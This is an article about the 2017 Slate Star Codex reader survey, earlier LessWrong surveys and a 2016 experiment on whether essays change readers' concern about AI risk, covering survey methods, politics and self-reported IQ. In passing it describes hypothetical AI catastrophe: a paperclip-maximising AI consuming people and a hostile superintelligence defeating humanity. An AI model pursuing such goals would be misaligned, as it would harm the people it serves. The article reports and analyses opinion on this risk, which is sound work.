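# The 2017 Slate Star Codex reader survey and readers' views on AI risk

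## The blog, LessWrong and the surveys before 2017

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog where the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote long essays on medicine, politics, statistics and other subjects that interested him. It began in early 2013 and continues as Astral Codex Ten (ACX). It became a gathering place for the rationalist community, a loose, mostly online network of people who try to reason more carefully and often debate how to do so. The encyclopaedia article *Slate Star Codex* quotes the journalist Sam Kriss, who called Alexander "a titanic figure in this scene" in a 2026 piece for Harper's and wrote that about two hundred cities had regular reader meetups.

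In January 2017 Alexander surveyed his readers, and about 5,500 responded (*SSC Survey 2017 Results*, 2017). He asked about their backgrounds, politics and habits, and how much of a threat to humanity they considered superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many early readers had come from LessWrong, a forum whose members had argued about AI and answered surveys about it since 2009. Those earlier surveys are the closest available baseline for the 2017 results.

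Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, started LessWrong as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog he had shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His essays there on probability, science and the mind, known as the Sequences, became the forum's common reading. Alexander posted on LessWrong as Yvain before he started SSC, and readers of each site later went to the other. Among respondents to the 2014 survey who had come to LessWrong from another blog, more named SSC than any other site, though that was only 40 people.

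In this community, AI risk meant the possibility that very capable AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity, possibly extinction. Members called such a system "unfriendly AI", though it did not have to hate people to be dangerous. The standard example was an AI with the goal of making paperclips, which would turn everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because nothing in its goal gave it a reason to stop. Yudkowsky also expected that an AI able to improve its own design might surpass humans too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on the problem in advance. Many people on the forum had doubts. Hanson expected a slower and more dispersed change. Of the 114 respondents in 2009 with a view on the Singularity (the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence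 transforms the world), 85 sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson.

### Three ways of asking

Surveyors have asked this community about AI risk in three formats, and the format strongly affects the answers. In a single-choice risk question, each respondent picks the catastrophe they consider most likely. Respondents answer a probability question with a percentage and a rating question with a number on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for level of concern.

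Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out most of humanity this century, and a 15% chance that a pandemic does. On a single-choice question, she would pick the pandemic. Asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, she would say 10%. Asked to rate her concern about AI from 1 to 5, she may well give a 4 or a 5, because a one-in-ten chance of near-extinction is frightening. A thousand people like her would produce a figure of 0% for AI in one survey and show serious worry about it in another, without being inconsistent.

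A single-choice question can also overstate concern about AI. Someone who gives AI 2% and every other danger 1% counts fully toward AI, despite being fairly relaxed about all of them. And if our respondent reads good news about vaccines and lowers her pandemic figure to 8%, her answer changes to AI even though her opinion of AI hasn't changed.

People on LessWrong were comfortable giving estimates as percentages. *Survey*, a post there about risks from AI, invited readers to answer the same questions its author was already emailing to experts, beginning with the years by which they would give a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Academics used percentages too. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander later described a 2012–2014 survey of 550 people by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Those working in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of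 an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, and ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. If the survey had instead asked each person to choose the most likely outcome, it could have recorded nobody in either group as choosing catastrophe.

### The LessWrong surveys

The first LessWrong survey, in 2009, drew 166 respondents. The second, in 2011, drew 1,090, and later surveys drew 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013, 1,503 in 2014 and 3,083 in 2016. *Surveys*, the forum's index of such posts by jimrandomh and Ravid, lists Alexander as the author of the results for 2011, 2012 and 2014, so he had years of experience surveying a closely related group before he surveyed SSC readers in 2017.

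The totals are a poor measure of growth. Alexander left the 2012 survey open for 23 days and the 2013 survey for 40, though he noted that 1,506 of the 2013 answers had arrived within the first 23 days, so some of the increase was real. The respondents also changed from year to year. He estimated that about 500 of the 2012 respondents had taken the survey the year before, and in 2014 only about half had taken any earlier one. Respondents chose whether to take part, which probably favoured the keenest members, though about half of the 2012 respondents had never posted anything. Most respondents were young and male. Their mean age was 27 in 2009 and 28 in 2016, and the share who were men fell from 96% to 84% between those years.

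Alexander published the wording of the single-choice question with the 2012 results. He had asked respondents which disaster they thought "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100", and the 2016 organisers kept that wording. The results posts for the other years have only a short description of the question: "possible existential risks" in Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* and "Type of Global Catastrophic Risk" in his *2014 Survey Results*. The 2009 survey also had a question of this kind, since a commenter on that year's results post, *survey results*, was puzzled that a respondent had picked an asteroid strike. Alexander did not report what share of respondents chose each answer that year.

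The survey's 90% threshold is peculiar. Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk, counts any event that permanently wrecks humanity's prospects. A plague that killed 95% of people would meet the survey's threshold, but it might not meet his definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt. An AI that took lasting control while leaving most people alive would meet his definition but not the survey's threshold.

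| Year | Respondents | Chose unfriendly AI | Chose engineered pandemic | AI share among those who picked a listed disaster | Mean chance of reaching 2100 without such a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | no figure | no figure | no figure | 73.1% |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 16.5% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 67.6% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 13.5% | 23.0% | 14.7% | 71.1% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 14.2% | 22.8% | 15.4% | 72.9% |
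| 2014 | 1,503 | 16.2% | 20.6% | 17.6% | 72.1% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 17.2% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 76.3% |

An engineered pandemic got the most votes in every survey, even though LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had spent years warning about AI. AI also trailed environmental collapse in 2012 and 2013, and nuclear war in 2016. The 2011 survey was the closest, with 194 votes for an engineered pandemic and 180 for AI, but natural pandemics were a separate option and took another 89. In that survey, 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences. That is more than twice the share who named AI, so many people who had read most of the Sequences still thought another catastrophe was more likely.

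The fifth column of the table gives AI's share each year among respondents who chose one of the eight disasters on the list. That share was 17.6% in both 2014 and 2016. Over the whole period it moved between about 15% and 18% in no steady direction, and respondents changed so much between surveys that little can be read into the small differences. The published shares seem to climb from 2012 onwards, and the 2016 organisers reported a one-point gain for AI since 2014. That gain arises because the 2016 percentages leave out people who skipped the question, whereas the earlier ones include them.

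Nuclear war did gain about four points between 2014 and 2016 on the same basis. The organisers could not tell whether new respondents or world events had caused the increase.

Some readers saw a contradiction in the pandemic result. In the comments on the 2014 results, one pointed out that pandemics had led for years while the community had done almost nothing to prevent them, and resolved to do better. Others replied that governments already spent billions on biosecurity, so extra help would matter more on a danger that few people were working on. The survey recorded only which risk respondents thought most likely, so someone who chose pandemics could still have thought AI deserved more attention. Donations offer a hint about which risks respondents thought deserved attention. In 2014 respondents reported giving an average of $512 over the year to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality,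 a sister organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, against $62.50 to all other charities working on existential risk. A few large donors produced those averages, and at least three quarters of the people who answered had given nothing in either category.

### The chance of catastrophe

All six surveys also asked for the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 80% each time, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The mean answers were lower, and imply a chance of disaster of 27% in 2009, 32% in 2011 and 24% in 2016. These figures cover all causes together. A respondent who gave humanity a 70% chance might have been thinking mainly of AI or mainly of plague, so the figures don't give a separate probability for AI.

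The mean of 72.14 that Alexander listed in 2014 under "P Global Catastrophic Risk" is the average probability that respondents gave to avoiding a global catastrophe, although the label suggests the opposite. The other years make this clear. He had labelled the same item "No catastrophic risk" in 2012, when the mean was 71.1, and the 2016 results give the full wording, with a mean of 76.3. In 2014, people who agreed with MIRI's mission tended to give lower numbers on this item (a weak correlation, of −0.17), which means they thought catastrophe slightly more likely. Alexander read the correlation the other way and found it weird.

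That fits an analysis that a commenter posted under the 2011 results. The commenter scored 822 respondents' attachment to LessWrong by combining their time in the community, their reading of the Sequences and their karma (the points that users earn when others vote for their posts), then compared the scores with their other answers. Respondents with higher scores gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 unharmed and were more likely to name unfriendly AI as the top danger. Long exposure may have persuaded them, or people who already worried about AI may have been the ones who stayed. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

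### The SSC companion survey of 2014

In 2014 Alexander ran a second questionnaire, *SSC Survey* (2014), for readers of his blog. He described it as very closely related to that year's LessWrong survey and told people to skip it if they had already taken that one and marked there that they read SSC. This split his readers' answers between the two surveys. Readers who also followed LessWrong could leave theirs in the LessWrong data, and the SSC form was mainly for the rest.

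The form had no question about the most likely catastrophe. In the question closest to AI risk, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that MIRI's "mission of doing mathematical research relevant to friendly self-improving artificial intelligence" was very important. A separate question covered whether MIRI was a well-run organisation, so respondents could approve of its mission without approving of the institute.

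LessWrong respondents rated the same two things that year, and their answers show the effect of the question format. The mean rating was 3.90 out of 5 for the mission, from 1,412 answers, and 3.23 for MIRI's effectiveness. At least half gave the mission a 4 or a 5, but only 16.2% of respondents to the same survey named unfriendly AI as the likeliest catastrophe. So many respondents thought that work on making AI safe was very important but that something else was more likely to kill most of humanity, like the invented respondent with her 10% and 15%. Agreeing with a research mission isn't quite the same as being worried, though, and some respondents may have rated it highly because they liked the mathematics.

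### The diaspora survey of 2016

By 2016 much of the conversation had moved from LessWrong to personal blogs, Tumblr, Reddit and private groups. That year's survey organisers tried to reach the people who had moved, and called it a diaspora survey. They got 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as in 2014, and took this as a sign that the community had scattered more than shrunk.

Many of the respondents in the larger 2016 total left questions blank. *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016), the post that announced the survey, had noted from the 2014 data that people answer fewer questions as they near the end and skip the tricky ones. In 2016 only 1,577 respondents, about half, answered the question on the most likely catastrophe, whereas just 6% had left it blank three years earlier. The 2016 figures for AI therefore come from people patient enough to get that far, who may have been more committed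 than the casual visitors the survey's wider reach had brought in.

SSC was one of the places the organisers had in mind. Their breakdown of effective altruists (people who try to work out where their money or effort does the most good) by community included 837 respondents for SSC and 354 for LessWrong. SSC was the largest community on that list, ten months before Alexander ran his own survey.

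## Who answered the 2017 survey, and their politics

Alexander opened the 2017 survey to everyone who read SSC. About 5,500 people responded, and 5,048 of them agreed to share their answers. He posted *SSC Survey 2017 Results* on 17 March, with a downloadable file of the shared answers. He warned that he hadn't really double-checked his calculations and suggested that anyone who cared about accuracy use the raw data. Several readers did, and some of the most useful figures come from the comments on his post.

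Respondents rated their concern about superintelligent AI and bioterrorism, and also answered questions about sleep, puns, optical illusions and scratchy clothing labels. Alexander had also hidden three doubled "the"s in the text and asked people how many they had spotted. Because the survey covered so many topics, people with strong feelings about AI had no special reason to take part, whereas a survey advertised as being about AI might have attracted them.

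The mean age was 30.6 and the median income was $57,000. The mean income was higher, about $96,400, because a few respondents reported incomes of around $10 million. Alexander knew that some big venture capitalists read the blog, so he left those answers in. The mean was $79,000 when respondents earning over $1 million were excluded. Many respondents had no income, since about a quarter were students.

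Commenters calculated further figures from the charts and the public dataset. About 90% of respondents were male and 88.5% were white, much as on LessWrong, and roughly 36% came from outside the United States. About 64% were atheists and 17% were theists. Nearly half favoured consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on its results, about twice the share among professional philosophers in a separate survey. Effective altruists made up 14% of respondents and gave an average of 6% of their income to charity, compared with 1.75% for everyone else.

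### Politics

Respondents placed themselves on a political scale from 1 (furthest left) to 10 (furthest right). The mean was 4.55, about one point left of the scale's midpoint of 5.5. Of the 5,335 people who answered, 1,703 (31.9%) chose 6 or above and 3,144 (58.9%) chose 4 or below.

The other 485 chose exactly 5, which counts as slightly left, although some of them probably took it for the middle. If all 485 had meant the actual midpoint, 5.5, the mean would rise only from 4.55 to about 4.60.

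Alexander also asked respondents to guess what share of them were right of centre. He expected most readers to be left-wing but to think everyone else was on the right. The average guess was 34.9%, only three points too high.

Respondents then rated their positions on particular issues from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3.

| Issue | Meaning of a higher score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gay marriage | more in favour of legal recognition | 4.5 |
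| Immigration | fewer restrictions | 3.5 |
| Feminism | more favourable | 3.3 |
| Minimum wage | a higher minimum wage | 2.9 |
| "Human biodiversity" | more favourable | 2.7 |
| Global warming | more sceptical | 2.0 |
| Donald Trump | more favourable | 1.7 |

Respondents gave firmly liberal answers on gay marriage, global warming and Trump. They were much less favourable to feminism, and their support for the minimum wage was slightly below neutral. Nearly 28% viewed "human biodiversity" favourably, a label for the claim that races differ genetically in ways that matter socially. This surprised some readers, given the other answers. One commenter suspected that people had just liked the word "diversity", but another pointed out that the question mentioned races explicitly.

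About 29% of respondents called themselves social democrats, 26% liberals and 24% libertarians, but only 6% conservatives. Another 5% were neoreactionaries, members of a small online movement that rejects democracy. Conservatives and neoreactionaries together made up about 11%, so most of the 31.9% who placed themselves on the right must have chosen another label, probably libertarian in most cases. Alexander had defined that label partly by minimal or no redistribution of wealth, yet the people who chose it gave basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) an average rating of 3.0, which is neutral.

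### The readers who comment

SSC's frequent commenters were more right-wing on average than its readers as a whole. Readers who never commented averaged 4.5 on the ten-point scale. The average was 4.7 among people who commented less than once a month, 5.1 among those who commented at least monthly and 5.2 among those who commented at least weekly. The 45 people who commented many times a week averaged 6.3, which is 1.8 points above the readers who never commented. That group is small, but the gap is larger than the margin of error on the group's average, which should be about 0.6 points if individual answers typically vary by about two points around the average.

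One reader analyzed the 93 people in the public dataset who commented at least weekly and found that they were about as white and as male as everyone else. But 13% were conservatives and 12% were neoreactionaries, more than double each group's share of all respondents.

Alexander underestimated the effect of this on the comments. Four of his five groups averaged left of centre, so he concluded that liberal comments were probably a very slight majority. A commenter called Iain objected that silent readers write no comments and occasional ones write very few, so the size of those groups was irrelevant. Another commenter, rlms, then wrote a program to count the comments on the previous 100 posts, and found that the 45 most prolific of the 1,933 commenters had written 49% of the comments.

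Those 45 weren't necessarily the same people as the 45 in the survey. But if their politics were similar, half the comments came from people averaging 6.3, and the other half would have to come from people averaging below about 4.7 for the whole to lean left. Even the people who commented less than once a month averaged 4.7, and every group that commented more often averaged further right. So Iain was probably correct that the comments leaned slightly to the right. When rlms labelled the most active commenters by hand, 36% of their comments came from people on the right, 32% from those on the left and 18% from libertarians, though some of those commenters disputed their labels.

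Readers rated the political bias of the comment section at exactly 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (biased conservative) to 5 (biased liberal). About 80% said they saw no bias or weren't bothered by it. Readers who were more liberal tended to find the comments conservative, and vice versa.

### The Mechanical Turk comparison

To see how unusual his readers were, Alexander paid 100 people in the United States and Britain to take a slightly edited version of the survey. He found them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They averaged 4.5 on the political scale, almost the same as SSC respondents. They were slightly more feminist and pro-Trump, and slightly less favourable to immigration and gay marriage. The only difference of more than a point was on the minimum wage, which nearly all the paid respondents supported.

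The two groups differed widely in other respects. The workers were 72% white, 68% male and 39% atheist. They were also happier, averaging 6.9 out of 10 against the readers' 6.0, even though the readers earned far more. Alexander thought this was probably the most striking result of the comparison.

With only 100 people, a percentage can easily be off by nine or ten points by chance, and Alexander said the sample was too small to settle anything. Mechanical Turk workers don't represent the public either. Commenters noted that the work paid less than a job at McDonald's, so it attracted people with few alternatives, including some who were supplementing disability payments. One worker reported a diagnosis of schizophrenia and six more suspected they had it, a rate Alexander called unheard of in any population. Some workers may have been clicking at random to finish sooner. The matching political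 averages therefore show only that SSC respondents were about as far left as another unrepresentative group of internet users.

### Sampling error and self-selection

Sampling error is a much smaller problem for the main survey. If the 5,335 people who answered the political question had been a random sample of readers, the standard error of the right-of-centre share would be √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share (0.319) and n is the number of people (5,335). That comes to 0.0064. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the share among all readers would probably lie between 30.6% and 33.2%.

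But the respondents were not a random sample, because readers chose whether to answer. If 10% of left-leaning readers took the survey and only 7% of right-leaning ones did, a result of 31.9% would mean that about 40% of all readers were right of centre, a difference of more than six times the margin of error. Even with response rates of 10% and 9%, the true share would be about 34%, which is still outside the margin. With 50,000 answers the margin would shrink to 0.4 points, but unequal response rates would distort the result just as much.

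Nobody knows the 2017 response rates, because nobody has a list of SSC's readers. The LessWrong surveys give some idea of how many people an open invitation can miss. In *2012 Survey Results* (2012), Alexander described people closely involved in that community who hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it. One friend spent her time in the forum's chat channel and another mostly went to meetups. About 600 people who had written something on the forum took part, while a member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments. Some of those accounts had no doubt been abandoned, but the survey must also have missed plenty of active members.

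The effort a survey takes also affects who answers it. *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* (2018), Slate Star Codex's invitation to a later edition, asked readers to donate about half an hour. People who dislike a blog rarely give its author that much time, and only one respondent in 2017 reported strongly disliking SSC.

People who had read the blog for more than two years averaged 4.7 on the political scale, compared with about 4.3 for those who had read it for less than a year. Alexander guessed that he had picked up some conservatives when he used to write more about the far right. If long-standing readers were more likely to answer, the readership as a whole was slightly further left than the survey average. The gap is only about 0.4 points, though, so this alone couldn't have moved the average far.

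### The argument over IQ scores

Respondents may also have given wrong answers. Their mean self-reported IQ was 138.5, a level fewer than one person in a hundred reaches, and many readers didn't believe it. The Mechanical Turk workers had reported an average of 111.

Alexander replied in the comments that this argument came up every year, and that the IQs people reported mostly matched their SAT scores when he converted them using a published table. One year he also asked for scores on the ACT, the other American college admission test, and those matched too. Another time he asked which IQ test people had taken, and those who had taken a recognised test with a psychologist reported about the same scores as everyone else. He accepted that many of the highest numbers probably came from childhood tests with poor age adjustments.

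A commenter called Vaniver, who had studied the earlier LessWrong data, thought the readers were very clever, but not as clever as their self-reported IQs implied. In the 2012 survey, self-reported IQs averaged 139, while scores on an online test, iqtest.dk, averaged 126. Vaniver converted the SAT scores to IQs and got about 128. Alexander had noticed the same gap in 2012 and distrusted the online test, because it agreed poorly with the other measures and people complained that it behaved strangely. The self-reported IQs and the online test scores each came from only about a third of that year's respondents, and not necessarily the same people.

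Vaniver also found the spread of the 2017 scores suspicious. In the public dataset, 78 people reported an IQ between 120 and 125, and 71 reported one between 150 and 155. In the general population, the lower band holds more than a hundred times as many people. For the reports to be accurate, people in the higher band would have to be well over a hundred times as likely to read SSC and answer the question. Others replied that a blog pitched at a certain level might attract a cluster of readers around that level, much as professional basketball attracts very tall people. But a blog doesn't screen its readers the way basketball teams screen players for height.

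Readers' accounts of their own answers support Vaniver. One thought they had entered an IQ score of 138 from about age seven, though they didn't really believe it. Another, whose mother remembered a childhood score of 139, left the question blank. Commenters from Ireland and Canada said hardly anyone they knew had taken an IQ test, except children whom schools or doctors had singled out.

Alexander later accepted much of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, he explained that his conversion table was wrong because it treated someone's rank on the SAT as their rank on an IQ test, although the two correlate at only about 0.8 to 0.85. The table would give a person 2.5 standard deviations above average on the SAT an IQ of 137.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the best guess is 2 standard deviations above average, or 130. The IQs converted from SAT scores had seemed to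 confirm the self-reported IQs because both were too high.

He also had new data from Spencer Greenberg of the website Clearer Thinking, who had given 3,700 people a set of cognitive tests and asked them about past scores. Those who reported an earlier IQ result claimed an average of 131 but averaged 114 on Greenberg's tests. People who remembered their SAT score averaged 116 on the tests, compared with 104 for people who had forgotten it, so missing answers were another source of bias. The paid online workers in the sample averaged 100, well below the 111 that the Mechanical Turk workers had claimed in 2017.

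Alexander's new estimate of the average IQ on LessWrong was about 128, the figure Vaniver had reached from the SAT scores. He proposed subtracting 10 to 15 points from the IQs his readers reported, which would put the 2017 average between 123.5 and 128.5. A comment on Astral Codex Ten puts the real average for that blog's readers between 120 and 130.

The IQs people reported in Greenberg's data were too high, but their order was still roughly right. Reported and tested IQ had a correlation of 0.54, though the correlation vanished among people who claimed an IQ above 140.

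## What readers said about AI risk in 2016 and 2017

In autumn 2016, a few months before the 2017 survey, Alexander ran an experiment to test whether an online essay could change his readers' minds about AI risk. About 3,600 people took part. Alexander explained in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that he assigned each of them one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Birth dates are unrelated to opinions about AI, so the five groups should have been similar at the start.

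Four of the five essays argued that AI was dangerous. One came from the blog Wait But Why, one was a draft of Alexander's FAQ about superintelligence, and the others were by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation. It served as a control because it made no case about AI risk. Alexander removed the authors' names and posted all five on SSC. About 70% of participants said they finished their essay, and only about 10% were fairly sure who had written it.

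### The effect of the essays

The main question, which Alexander had chosen in advance, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. About half of the participants answered it both before and after reading. The other half answered only afterwards, because Alexander worried that people would stick to their earlier number or raise it to please him. He found no sign that answering beforehand had made a difference, so he combined the data from both groups.

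Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points after participants read the essays. All five groups then averaged between 5 and 6, so the average beforehand was roughly 4.5 to 5.5. Both ranges are near the middle of the scale. The participants had volunteered for a study of AI risk on the blog of someone who took the subject seriously, yet they were only moderately worried about it, both before and after reading.

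The differences between the four AI essays were small enough to be chance, but their readers ended up significantly more concerned than the control group. Alexander charted the group averages but gave no figure in the text for that gap. The gap would measure the essays' effect better than the 0.5-point rise, because people's answers can shift just from thinking about a question twice. One commenter wanted another group to answer the questions again without reading anything, to show how much answers shift on their own.

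Another commenter, PedroS, used the published data to calculate the share of readers each essay had persuaded. It was between 62% and 64% for the AI essays and 50% for the control essay, which was about simulations. If half the control readers became more worried about AI, the arguments in the AI essays can't have caused most of the change among their readers either. But PedroS didn't explain the method, and the shares don't fit well with the average rise of 0.5. If about 60% of people became more worried and 5% became less worried, nearly everyone in the first group would have to have moved by a single point to produce that average, and Alexander mentions people who jumped by three or more.

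Some readers were amazed that the essays had done equally well. Several had found Cantor's essay dry and academic (Cantor replied that it was about a fifth as long as the others), while others thought the Wait But Why essay was the worst. A commenter called Salem concluded that logic wasn't persuading anyone, and that reading about AI risk had just put the subject in people's minds. That may be right, but the four essays made overlapping arguments, so we'd also expect similar results if people found those arguments convincing.

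### The steps of the argument

Participants also rated how likely they thought each step towards an AI catastrophe was, again from 1 to 10.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Will we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Will it become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Will it become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Would a superintelligent AI turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
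| Would a hostile superintelligence defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

All the increases were statistically significant. Readers' doubts were mainly about whether human-level AI would arrive this century and whether it would become superintelligent within a year. Alexander found this encouraging because the case for concern doesn't strictly depend on either. An AI that takes twenty years to surpass human abilities could still be dangerous.

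The one-year score may also understate how many readers expected a sudden leap. A commenter, alexmennen, thought such a leap likely but had given a low answer because it might begin only when AI was well beyond human level, and getting that far could take more than a year.

The scores can't be reliably converted into probabilities, because the ends of the scale were labelled only "Very unlikely" and "Very likely". As the commenter switchnode pointed out, someone who picked 1 might have meant 10% or one in ten thousand. On the questions switchnode checked, 15 to 20% of people had picked 1 or 10. The result also depends on the method of conversion. Leaving out the one-year question, dividing the other "before" scores by ten and multiplying them gives 0.57 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.68, or about an 18% chance of catastrophe. If 1 means 0% and 10 means 100%, the same answers give 14%.

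A reader quoted the full wording of the hostility question in the comments on Alexander's *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, the post that invited people back for a second round. The question covered an AI that was merely "in conflict with human interests", and respondents were to assume "no particular efforts to avert this". Someone who thought AI would be deadly without such efforts, but trusted researchers to make them, could therefore give a high score for hostility and a low one for overall concern. One commenter found four people in the data who had given 10 to the arrival of human-level AI, to its hostility and to its victory, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another suggested that they might have been counting on smart people to deal with the problem.

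### Familiarity and concern

About 2% of participants had never heard of the debate over AI risk, 38% knew a little about it, and 60% were at least pretty familiar with it. People who knew more about the debate tended to think the issue more important, with a correlation of 0.47, which is fairly strong for a survey of opinions. Squaring the correlation gives 0.22, so differences in familiarity would account for about 22% of the variation in how important people thought AI risk was.

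Alexander suggested that people study the subject because they already think it matters, but studying it could also make them more concerned. The 2011 LessWrong data had left the same question open. The experiment helps answer it because Alexander decided who read what. The people he gave an AI essay ended up more concerned than those he gave the control, so reading explains at least some of the link. Half a point is a small effect, but some of these readers had been coming across such essays for years.

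Alexander looked separately at the people who knew only a little. Their concern rose by 0.8 points, and he judged that this wasn't very different from the average of 0.5. But that average includes them. If 38% of participants rose by 0.8 and the overall rise was 0.5, the remaining 62% must have risen by only about 0.3:

(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.3

On those figures, people who knew little about the debate changed their views more than twice as much as everyone else. This may be because better-informed people had already seen the arguments, though people who start with lower scores also have more room to rise.

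### Politeness and drop-out

Alexander sent out the second round in October, about a month after the first. The form initially had no option for people whose birth dates ended in 8, who belonged to the control group, but he fixed this when a reader told him. In the second round, average concern had fallen by about 0.2 points, leaving roughly two-thirds of the original effect. Readers of every AI essay were still significantly more concerned than the control group. Concern fell most among Cantor's readers, which Alexander attributed to noise.

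A commenter called suntzuanime doubted that the essays had really persuaded anyone, since participants could easily tell an essay about AI from one about simulations and some might have raised their scores out of politeness. Alexander replied that people in the control group kept asking what their essay had to do with AI risk, so they evidently hadn't realized it was the control. He had also withheld the first round of questions from half the participants so that they wouldn't have an earlier score to raise.

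Suntzuanime, a commenter, objected that people who feel like agreeing with someone will give a higher number whether or not they have written one down before, and wondered whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" than Alexander ran the study. Alexander hoped to try again after a year, when people would have forgotten which essay they had read, but two readers told him they would certainly remember.

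One person in the control group hadn't considered that there might be a control group. Another found it obvious and repeated their earlier answers as well as they could remember them. A third thought the simulation essay had made them slightly more sceptical about human-level AI. The control was therefore less neutral than Alexander intended. The lasting effect is some evidence that readers weren't only being polite, since people probably don't feel obliged to an essay for a whole month, but they were still answering a blogger they liked.

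The other main objection was about people who took the first survey but not the second. The second survey had 2,347 respondents, 1,280 fewer than the first. The commenter Danielfrank suggested that those who dropped out had found the idea of AI risk nauseating and didn't want to think about it any more. If the least convinced had left, the average among those remaining would have gone up without anyone changing their mind.

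Alexander answered that the rise had happened within the first session, before anyone could drop out, and that concern had then gone down. This explains why dropout couldn't have caused the original rise of 0.5 points, but the two-thirds that lasted could still be an overestimate. If all 1,280 missing people had gone back to what they thought before reading, the lasting rise across all participants would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.3. Some people dropped out for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as one commenter who missed the second survey because they didn't read the blog very regularly.

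### The 2017 questions

The main survey, in January 2017, included the question "How concerned are you about superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity?" It came right after the same question about bioterrorism. The two appeared between a question on whether people think in words and another on whether they can picture things in their minds.

*SSC Survey 2017 Results* shows the answers to both questions only as charts. Alexander wrote out the averages for about twenty other questions, but there doesn't seem to be a published average for either of these. The first person to comment was surprised by the "middling results on AI risk". Another commenter, sty_silver, was disappointed that only 10% had chosen "very concerned". We can't work out an average from that 10%, because the other respondents could have been almost as worried or not worried at all. It also doesn't show that SSC readers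 were less worried than LessWrong members. About 17% of LessWrong members had named AI as the most likely catastrophe in 2016, but they could choose only one.

Sty_silver wanted Alexander to write about AI more often, and cited the persuasion experiment as evidence that it would work. Suntzuanime replied that turning SSC into an outlet for propaganda would quickly ruin it. Someone else asked whether sty_silver was less confident because so many fellow readers disagreed. Sty_silver said that even a 10% chance of the danger being real would make it one of the most important issues in the world.

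Other readers explained why they weren't more worried. One, alexsloat, expected hardware limits to prevent explosive growth in intelligence, and doubted that any mind could understand itself well enough to redesign itself. Participants in the 2016 experiment had also found this step the least likely. Others replied that the growth only had to be too fast for people to manage, and that an AI could improve itself one part at a time without understanding the whole. A reader called Joe argued that advanced AIs might well be conscious, in which case a future full of them could be a thriving civilisation even if they didn't share our aims.

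### Worry about AI and worry in general

The bioterrorism question makes the AI question much more useful. Suppose two readers both say they're very concerned about AI. If one is just as concerned about bioterrorism, they may be a worrier or someone who likes to pick the top of any scale. If the other barely thinks about bioterrorism, they have a particular worry about AI. Comparing each person's two answers removes much of the difference in temperament between readers. It also helps with a problem that one participant raised in 2016, when they said they liked the numbers 3 and 7 and had no clear idea what a 3 for concern meant.

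The same comparison could help show whether the community had something to do with readers' concern about AI. If people who had read SSC for over two years were more worried about AI than new readers were, but no more worried about bioterrorism, then something about the blog was probably responsible, either because it persuaded people or because unconcerned readers left. But LessWrong members had ranked engineered pandemics above AI for years, so the community may have made people more worried about both, in which case the comparison would miss part of the effect.

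The survey also asked whether respondents identified with LessWrong, which would help separate the blog's influence from the forum's. A better test of the blog's influence would exclude those who did and check whether concern still rose with years of reading among the rest. It would also compare readers with similar politics, because long-standing readers were slightly further right. If right-leaning readers worried more or less about AI for some unrelated reason, that difference could look like an effect of time spent on the blog.

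The public dataset made such tests possible, but no results seem to have been published. Alexander searched the data for unexpected correlations and listed the stronger ones, none of which involved AI. But he left out any he considered obvious, and he might well have put a link between LessWrong and worry about AI in that category. One commenter asked whether people who work with computers were more or less concerned about AI, and got no answer.

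In the comments on *SSC Survey 2017 Results*, a reader posting as "Anon." compared self-reported IQ with many other answers and found no correlation with concern about AI or bioterrorism. People who reported higher IQs were more concerned about global warming and more in favour of immigration.

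## Later surveys of SSC, ACX and LessWrong readers

In 2017, Alexander asked readers to rate their concern about superintelligent AI. Repeating the question every year would have shown how their views changed as AI improved. He kept running the surveys, but only the 2022 one clearly included a question about concern over AI, and he doesn't seem to have published an average for it from any of the later surveys.

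About 5,500 people responded to the survey in 2017, 8,077 in 2018, 8,171 in 2019 and 8,043 in 2020. After the blog became ACX, 7,341 responded in 2022, 5,981 in 2024 and 5,975 in 2025.

Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Please Take The 2018 SSC Reader Survey* invited anyone who had read even one post on the blog to take part. He split the questions into three sections of about ten minutes each, so that people in a hurry could stop after the first. Some readers thought his time estimate was too low. One spent about 45 minutes on the first two sections and skipped the third, so any question there would have reached only the more patient readers.

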